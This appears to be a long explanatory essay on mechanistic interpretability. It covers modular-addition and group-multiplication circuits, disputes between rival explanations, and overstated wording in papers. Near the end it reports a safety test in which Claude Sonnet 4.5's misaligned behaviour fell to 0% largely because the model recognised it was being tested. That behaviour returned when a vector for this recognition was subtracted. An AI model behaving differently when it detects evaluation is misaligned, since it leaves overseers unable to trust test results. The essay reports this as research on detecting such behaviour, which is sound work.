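| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
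| Total | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but the highest-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This matters more on a clock with 113 hours, where a single frequency gives the best wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

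A person would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The program analogy suggested that there was an algorithm to find, but not which one. The main clue to the algorithm was that the network's weights and activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased.

### Evidence that the network uses the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first checked whether the formulas fit. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3, over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 feed-forward neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

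They then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, which increased the prediction error by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the error a lot, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The network computes its answer from ten directions in the feed-forward layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing these directions raised the error from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability (4.73).

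The algorithm also helped explain how the network learned. The network soon got all its training examples right, but failed on new pairs of numbers until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy rose suddenly. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training, and found that most of the algorithm formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy rose suddenly only later, as training removed the weights that stored memorised examples.

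This is close to the best evidence available for an algorithm, and it supports the analogy well, but other researchers have since revised the account.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. They called the algorithm above the Clock, and noticed that step 2 requires the network to multiply, which attention makes possible. When they held the attention weights constant to prevent this multiplication, the network still learned to add perfectly.

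They concluded that it used another algorithm, which they named the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. The direction of that point reveals the answer, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The score becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{n}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right)$$

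On a seven-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. The Clock with $k = 1$ gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case. The Pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.62 and 0.22, because the point halfway between the two numbers gets closer to the centre as they get farther apart on the circle. A second circle with $k = 2$ compensates by giving 2 + 6 a score of 0.90.

The two algorithms therefore predict different scores, even though they give the same answers. In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With only one circle left, this network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

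Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circles as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition. The difference may come partly from Zhong and colleagues' strict cut-off for circles and the range of networks they trained.

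Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned the distinction between the two algorithms in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one network of each kind from the earlier study and examined the inputs to all the feed-forward neurons that share a frequency. In both networks these inputs formed a filled disc, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the standard and fixed-attention versions were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise naturally. But Zhong and colleagues measured large differences in the output scores of their two networks, so whether the networks count as the same depends partly on which measurements matter.

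McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that both kinds of network carry out a single, more general algorithm. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits every frequency. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. In the network the narrowing is approximate, with each neuron responding to a range of similar answers. McCracken and colleagues compare the two kinds of network to ordinary software, where two versions of the same search algorithm can compile into very different machine code.

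Researchers still accept the circles, the frequencies and the account of how the network reads off its answer, but they disagree about how it gets from two angles to their sum. Even for a network this small, the question of which program it runs has more than one reasonable answer, depending on how much detail the description includes.

### Two accounts of shuffling cards

A harder task is to combine shuffles. The network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and combining any two always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group and call the combining operation multiplication. As *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out, the test contains only new combinations of shuffles seen in training, so a network can succeed only by learning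 the rule for combining them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle $g$ into a matrix $\rho(g)$. Mathematicians know how to choose these matrices so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ is the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network multiplies the two matrices and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

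where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula becomes $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n)$, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the product of the larger matrices from the neurons' activations raised the error from almost zero to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for uniform guessing. About 12% of the variation in the neurons that handled those matrices was unexplained, but removing that part didn't hurt performance, so Chughtai and colleagues suggested it was a by-product.

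In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to sets of shuffles called cosets. One coset contains all the shuffles that move the top card to the bottom.

A neuron could test for this coset by assigning, for example, the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places in the pack. If the first shuffle moves the top card to the second place, the neuron adds 2. If the second shuffle moves the card in the second place to the bottom, the neuron subtracts 2. The total is 0, and the two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. If the second shuffle instead moves the card in the fourth place to the bottom, the neuron subtracts −2. The total is 4, and the top card ends up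 somewhere else.

A positive total therefore rules out the coset. The neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. Testing all 25 combinations of a card's starting and final place is enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

Stander and colleagues worked hard to understand why the two studies disagreed. They write that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

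### Asking an explanation for a guarantee

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both studies had missed. The matrices in the first account rearrange a small set of vectors among themselves. The main set of matrices rearranges five evenly spaced vectors, which change places as the five cards do. This explains why one group of researchers saw matrices and the other saw sets of shuffles.

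Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations on the principle that if we understand a network, we should be able to prove something about its accuracy without running it on every input. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of shuffles, it then calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network, and how much the real network's differences could reduce that lead. If the lead is at least 5, for example, and the differences can reduce it by no more than 3, the real network must give the right answer.

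A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee, perhaps to 0%, but can't make it false, because the program also measures how far the real network departs from the explanation. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is only useful here if it makes the calculation faster.

With the new explanation, the calculation took a third as long as trying every pair, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Others might still manage it, but the failure counts seriously against explanations that had seemed complete. The ablations in the first study had not exposed the gap. For the remaining 55%, either the new explanation is also incomplete or the calculation is too cautious, and we can't tell which from the low guarantee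 alone.

### Swaps that should make no difference

Few networks are simple enough for such proofs. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, works on a wider range of networks. Researchers used it to test the circuit in GPT-2 small by swapping activations between inputs.

Suppose someone claims that after a certain layer, a network that adds modulo 7 uses only the sum of the two numbers. Since 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 have the same sum, copying the layer's activations from 2 + 6 to 3 + 5 should then leave the output unchanged. If the network uses the Pizza algorithm with $k = 1$, however, the copy lowers the score of the right answer from 0.62 to 0.22, so the claim is incomplete.

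Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer trained to decide whether a string of brackets is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. They hypothesized that the network makes two checks, whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and whether any bracket closes before its partner opens. Scrubbing preserved most but not all of the network's performance, so the hypothesis was a good but incomplete description of what the network does. They used the shortfall to refine their description of how the network makes the checks.

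A hypothesis that treats every detail as important allows hardly any swaps, so it passes easily. A good score is therefore more impressive for a simple hypothesis, though a different hypothesis might score equally well.

### More than one program for the same network

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied how often several explanations fit the same network. They used networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list and check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed causal tests on the same network.

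It is easy to build an example. Suppose a network should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

and answers yes if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above one half. One researcher might describe this as arithmetic: count the ones, then subtract 2 if there are two of them. Another might describe it as logic: the first neuron detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the output is "at least one but not both". The two descriptions agree on all four inputs. They also predict the same yes-or-no answer if we copy either neuron's activation from one input to another.

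Reverse engineers of ordinary software also face this problem, since different source code can compile into the same machine code. They usually don't mind, because any version that predicts what the program will do is good enough. The same reasoning applies to explanations of a network if they agree on every case that matters, but not if they agree only on the cases researchers tested.

A related problem is that an explanation of one network may not apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting values learned different sets of matrices, even with the same architecture and training data. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Sean Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four small language models. These heads appeared in every model,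 usually after about 1,000 training steps, but in different layers. A component's function and the timing of its development may carry over to other networks better than its location.

### The rival picture: networks as weather

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the program analogy. They reasonably call the existence of a human-readable process inside a network an assumption. They regard networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the important patterns appear only at a larger scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule of air, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

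They also argue that large models are unlikely to have short, adequate explanations. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were adequate, they suggest, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. Shortening an explanation by leaving out details would lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list disappointing results, including the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset and the poor performance of sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent. They recommend working from the top down, by finding and adjusting patterns of activity spread across many neurons.

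This is also an argument from analogy, so it needs the same kind of testing. We can ignore individual gas molecules because they are interchangeable, and averages such as temperature and pressure capture most of what matters. Some parts of a network behave a little like that, since Llama2 tolerated swaps between neighbouring middle layers. But in the modular addition network, removing any of five frequencies did serious damage, while removing the rest did none. Biology is also an awkward example for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because biologists have explained a great deal at the level of molecules, including how a change to one gene causes sickle cell disease. Olah seems comfortable with both pictures. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compares a network to a mysterious program found on the internet and to an alien organism.

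The argument from size doesn't hold for every network. The one that learned modular addition has more than 200,000 weights, yet five frequencies and three formulas describe nearly everything it does. But modular addition has a short solution. No formula gives the capital of every country, so a language model has to store such facts one by one, and a complete explanation would have to list them. Olah never promised a short explanation, and he points out that people eventually understand programs as large as operating systems.

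The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. Wu and colleagues' proofs cover every input, but the task has only 14,400 inputs, and the calculation still takes a third as long as trying them all. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a large language model. But working from the top down doesn't avoid the difficulty. Like a single activation, a pattern across many neurons can be present without the network using it, so it needs the same causal tests.

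Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote partly in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who rejects the old view that networks are inscrutable black boxes. Some recent work on arithmetic supports Amodei. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a network trained to produce images of the answers to arithmetic problems also relies on trigonometric identities.

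In the more telling case of modular multiplication, earlier researchers had found what looked like a jumble of every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from using a mathematical tool designed for addition. On a seven-hour clock, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 3 by 5, which are $3^1$ and $3^5$, we can add the exponents and get $3^6$, which is 1. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, a few clear frequencies appeared, and the network turned out to be adding the exponents.

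So a network can look unreadable because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Here they could find the right ones because mathematicians had already worked out the theory of modular multiplication, but there is no such theory for most of what a language model does.

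## How borrowed words strengthen claims beyond the evidence

A researcher who studied the modular addition network could report that a few formulas closely predicted its activations, or write, "We reverse-engineered the network's algorithm." The second version is easier to remember, but it suggests that the account is complete and that no other account would fit. Two groups have examined how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports, and psychologists have tested whether such wording influences readers.

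### Comparing the wording with the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording suggested:

| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, displaying attention weights | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
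| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity | "stores", "encodes", "performs", "the circuit" |

The gap is the number of rungs by which a claim's wording goes beyond what the method supports. If researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" whether a noun is plural, the gap is two rungs.

Of the 185 claims that they could score, 99 had a gap, which is 53.5%. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. For 12 of the 99, it depended entirely on the word "the" or on a conventional verb, and excusing those lowers the figure to 47%. The average rate also varied by type of paper:

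| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied work | 7 | 35% |

Some of these groups are very small, so only the contrast between circuit discovery and applied work deserves much attention. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied papers do better because they describe how well a method worked rather than what the model does internally. For example, one of the two papers they cite as good examples reports that probes "fail to generalise", which describes how well the probes worked.

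The terms "performs" and "the circuit" typically describe activation patching results, but they suggest that no other components could do the task. Joshi and colleagues attribute most of the one-rung gaps between claims and evidence to this pattern. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads partly take over when the heads that normally do a task are ablated.

The word "stores" appears in work that uses causal tracing and editing. Those methods show that a component affects the answer, so "mediates" would be accurate. One paper in the sample used both words, so the weaker one was available. Hase and colleagues found that edits do not necessarily work best where tracing finds the fact, contrary to what a reader who takes "stores" literally would expect.

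The third pattern is claiming to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm based on ablations and weight analysis. In the example Joshi and colleagues describe, the evidence is good because several groups have replicated the findings and the mathematical setting supports strong conclusions, but the word "fully" is still stronger than the method justifies.

"Circuit" comes from electronics, "stores" from filing or computer memory, and "reverse-engineering" from the study of machines and software. But the study scored wording by the strength of its causal claim, regardless of whether it came from an analogy. The ordinary causal phrase "is responsible for" also counts as third-rung wording, so the 53.5% figure doesn't estimate how often analogies cause overstatement.

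### How far to trust the count

Language models did most of the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main results, and a check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven models, including Claude, then scored all the claims again from the same instructions. Their agreement was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance.

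The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% with DeepSeek V3 as the annotator to 66% with Mistral Large. Claude found a gap in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the search tools and human oversight it had the first time. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the estimate depends heavily on the annotator.

The scoring rules also make gaps more likely. "May encode" counts the same as "encodes", and a paper with "the circuit" in its abstract gets no credit for a later caveat that other circuits may exist. The treatment of "encodes" is also inconsistent. The scoring guide puts it on the third rung, but a checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, a researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" hasn't overstated anything. The inconsistency probably reflects how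 ambiguous the word has become more than it reflects carelessness.

Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured what a hurried reader, or a policymaker quoting an abstract, might wrongly conclude. How carefully an author words a finding doesn't show whether it is true.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

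Lin and Liu looked for a different kind of omission. An experiment can identify a cause only under certain conditions, which Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. One such assumption is that a patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway.

None of the ten papers in their audit had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of the assumptions elsewhere, and four didn't state them at all. In eight papers, the authors relied at least partly on a good score, such as high faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score would justify it. The other two were mainly about how such scores can mislead.

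Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger check had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the two coders in that check read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract doesn't normally show whether a paper has such a section, so only the original ten papers support this finding.

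The larger check is more informative about abstracts, though the coders often disagreed. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

Checking whether a paper has this section is also a rather strict test, since machine learning has no custom of writing one. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from economics, where authors are expected to state early what must be true for them to infer a cause from their data.

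### Three explanations for strong wording

Researchers who picture a layer as a filing cabinet may write "stores" because the analogy has led them to believe that the fact really is in one place. The electricity experiments make this plausible, since students who used different analogies made somewhat different mistakes. If this explanation is right, the belief should also affect what researchers do next, such as tracing a fact to decide where to edit it.

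The use of "encodes" may be only a convention, since Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often use it informally to mean "is decodable from". They also found gaps between claims and evidence at similar rates in abstracts (53.3% of claims) and elsewhere (52.9%). This suggests a habit shared across the field, because authors who chose strong words to attract readers would have more reason to use them in the abstract. However, they might repeat the abstract's wording in the rest of the paper.

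The history of the word "mechanistic" provides some evidence of the desire for impact, which is hard to observe directly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels in an image. In its narrow sense, the term requires a claim about causes. People later used it for any study of a network's internals, then for the work of one community, and finally for all interpretability research.

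Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that researchers who already studied language models adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" partly because it had attracted students, money and attention. The second and third explanations can overlap here. Some people adopt a word because it attracts attention, and newcomers then use it because everybody else does. But these incentives may not explain why somebody writes that a layer "stores" something, because that is a claim about the layer rather than the name of a field.

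Neither audit can distinguish the three explanations, because any of them could produce the same sentence. To separate the first two, researchers could show the same tracing result to people who had written "stores" and people who had written "mediates", and ask them to predict whether an edit to a different layer would work. The first group should be more doubtful if the word reflects a belief about storage, while the two groups should give similar answers if it is only a convention. To look for the effect of incentives, researchers could compare how the same authors describe a result in their working notes and in the submitted paper.

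### What the wording does to readers

Readers may take a word seriously even if the author means nothing special by it. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed stronger enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. When asked to underline the most influential part of the report, most students chose the statistics and only 3% chose the metaphor.

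In a second experiment, changing a single word in the report produced a similar difference, with 71% of people proposing enforcement after reading "beast" and 54% after reading "virus". To check whether the word had this effect outside the metaphor, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked other people to give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report with no metaphor. The difference disappeared, with 64% and 65% proposing enforcement.

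The position of the metaphor seemed to matter too. When people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or prisons. When the metaphor was moved to the last sentence, it had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor affects how people understand what they read next. If so, a borrowed word in a paper's title or abstract could influence readers more than the same word in its conclusion.

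Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to find the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a neutral version in which crime was a "problem", and also tested a version without phrases that could support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In the largest of their four experiments, with more than 1,000 people, 53% of those who read about a beast chose enforcement first, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, the report made people favour enforcement more, whichever word it used.

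Steen and colleagues were following up *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), which asked people to choose from a list of policies, so their study did not exactly repeat the 2011 one, where most of the evidence came from open questions. A later reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since the early studies, and that the metaphors still made a difference after accounting for this shift. The effect may be real, but if it depends on the list of options and the state of public opinion, it isn't a strong basis for predicting how the word "stores" affects readers of a technical paper.

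A second group of experiments is closer to interpretability because it concerns explanations. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes how the good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Each came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people found explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience included. In a follow-up, the effect was especially strong for bad explanations, and experts thought the addition made good ones worse.

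These results are disputed as well. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate such effects had failed. In their experiments, people found the same neuroscience persuasive only when it supported what they already believed.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing to be explained. Calling a set of heads "the name-copying circuit" could have this effect. It might seem to explain why the heads copy names, even though the label only describes what they do.

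None of these experiments involved interpretability papers or researchers, and the neuroscience effect appeared in people without advanced training. Specialists probably know that "the circuit" often means "the circuit we found". The experiments are more relevant to officials and journalists, who may read only the abstract.

### Naming the quantity and stating the assumptions

The most direct remedy is for authors to say what they measured. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to name the quantity, identify the rung of the method and of the claim, list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, and say where the result applies. For example, instead of "layer 6 stores the capital of France", a researcher might write, "Replacing layer 6's output lowered the probability of 'Paris' by 20 percentage points on average over 500 prompts." If strong wording is only a habit, it should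 be easy to correct.

The objection to such careful sentences is that they often answer a less interesting question. People usually want to know how the model recalls the capital, and a complete answer may require the kind of counterfactual claim that Joshi and colleagues consider largely unverifiable. Researchers who followed the checklist strictly would have to leave many of these questions open. That seems better than answering them wrongly, but others may still shorten a careful sentence to "layer 6 stores the capital".

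Lin and Liu would also require the abstract to state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, how the experiment identifies the cause. The main text would list the assumptions and, for each important one, give a test or a possible refutation and explain what would change if that assumption were false. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, one assumption would be that the circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task.

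Critics could say that interpretability is engineering, or that formal requirements are premature in a young field. Lin and Liu reply that engineers can avoid the requirement by not using causal language, and that authors only have to state the assumptions their experiments already depend on. A more serious worry is that authors will paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real disclosures from empty ones, but they also provide templates for authors to copy, which makes empty ones easier to write. Requiring authors to test at least one assumption would help more, because a test can produce evidence against the assumption.

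### Philosophical criteria for explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that an explanation that deserves strong wording should be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation.

An explanation of a model can be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition give the same answers, so only a test of explanatory faithfulness can show which one a network uses.

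This standard assumes there is something understandable to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption explicitly as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new inputs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. But it may be false for behaviour that depends on a huge number of small influences.

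Williams and colleagues think that researchers in the field already assume too much in some of the language they use. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of dividing a network into parts as "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor that goes back to Plato. An animal has joints whether or not anybody carves it, so the phrase suggests that a network has one natural division into parts. Researchers who accept this will see a problem when a larger sparse autoencoder splits a feature in two, but it may not be one if different divisions suit different purposes.

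They also object to using "feature" for both a property of the input, such as a curve, and the part of the network that represents it. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. Using separate words would take little effort and would make it clear whether a paper is about what a model represents or how it does so.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match an idealised account contained in the model, while Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the model. The second approach is more flexible, but it needs a clear purpose and a test, or almost any division could count as useful for something.

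### Judging work by practical results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a Google DeepMind team proposed paying less attention to whether an account of a network is complete. It recommended choosing a task with a measurable result that stands in for a more distant goal, and trying simple methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, often judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations using few entries. It concluded that it would have learned more by testing them on tasks, because nobody knew what a slightly better reconstruction meant.

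Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the test had fallen to 0%, largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of the mechanism to do this. A vector from one pair of contrasting prompts worked better than anything they got from sparse autoencoders.

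This approach lets researchers have an impact without claiming to have found "the mechanism". But a method can succeed at the chosen task and fail at the real goal. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a test full of such thoughts but miss a more careful liar. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a task supports a broader conclusion only if researchers can rule out other explanations that would also fit that task but fail elsewhere.

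Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), makes a similar objection. Gao compares the approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when the software will stop working. But Gao admits that every method currently scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Authors therefore use weaker measures, and have little reason to adopt stricter ones that would make their results look less impressive. Gao argues that the field should give more credit for rigour.

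Practical tests don't remove the problem of wording. Researchers suppressed what they call "evaluation awareness" in Claude, a term borrowed from human psychology. The rise from 0% to 8% shows that subtracting the vector changed the model's behaviour. To show that reduced awareness of the test caused the change, researchers also have to rule out side effects of the intervention, which the DeepMind team describes as a core difficulty.
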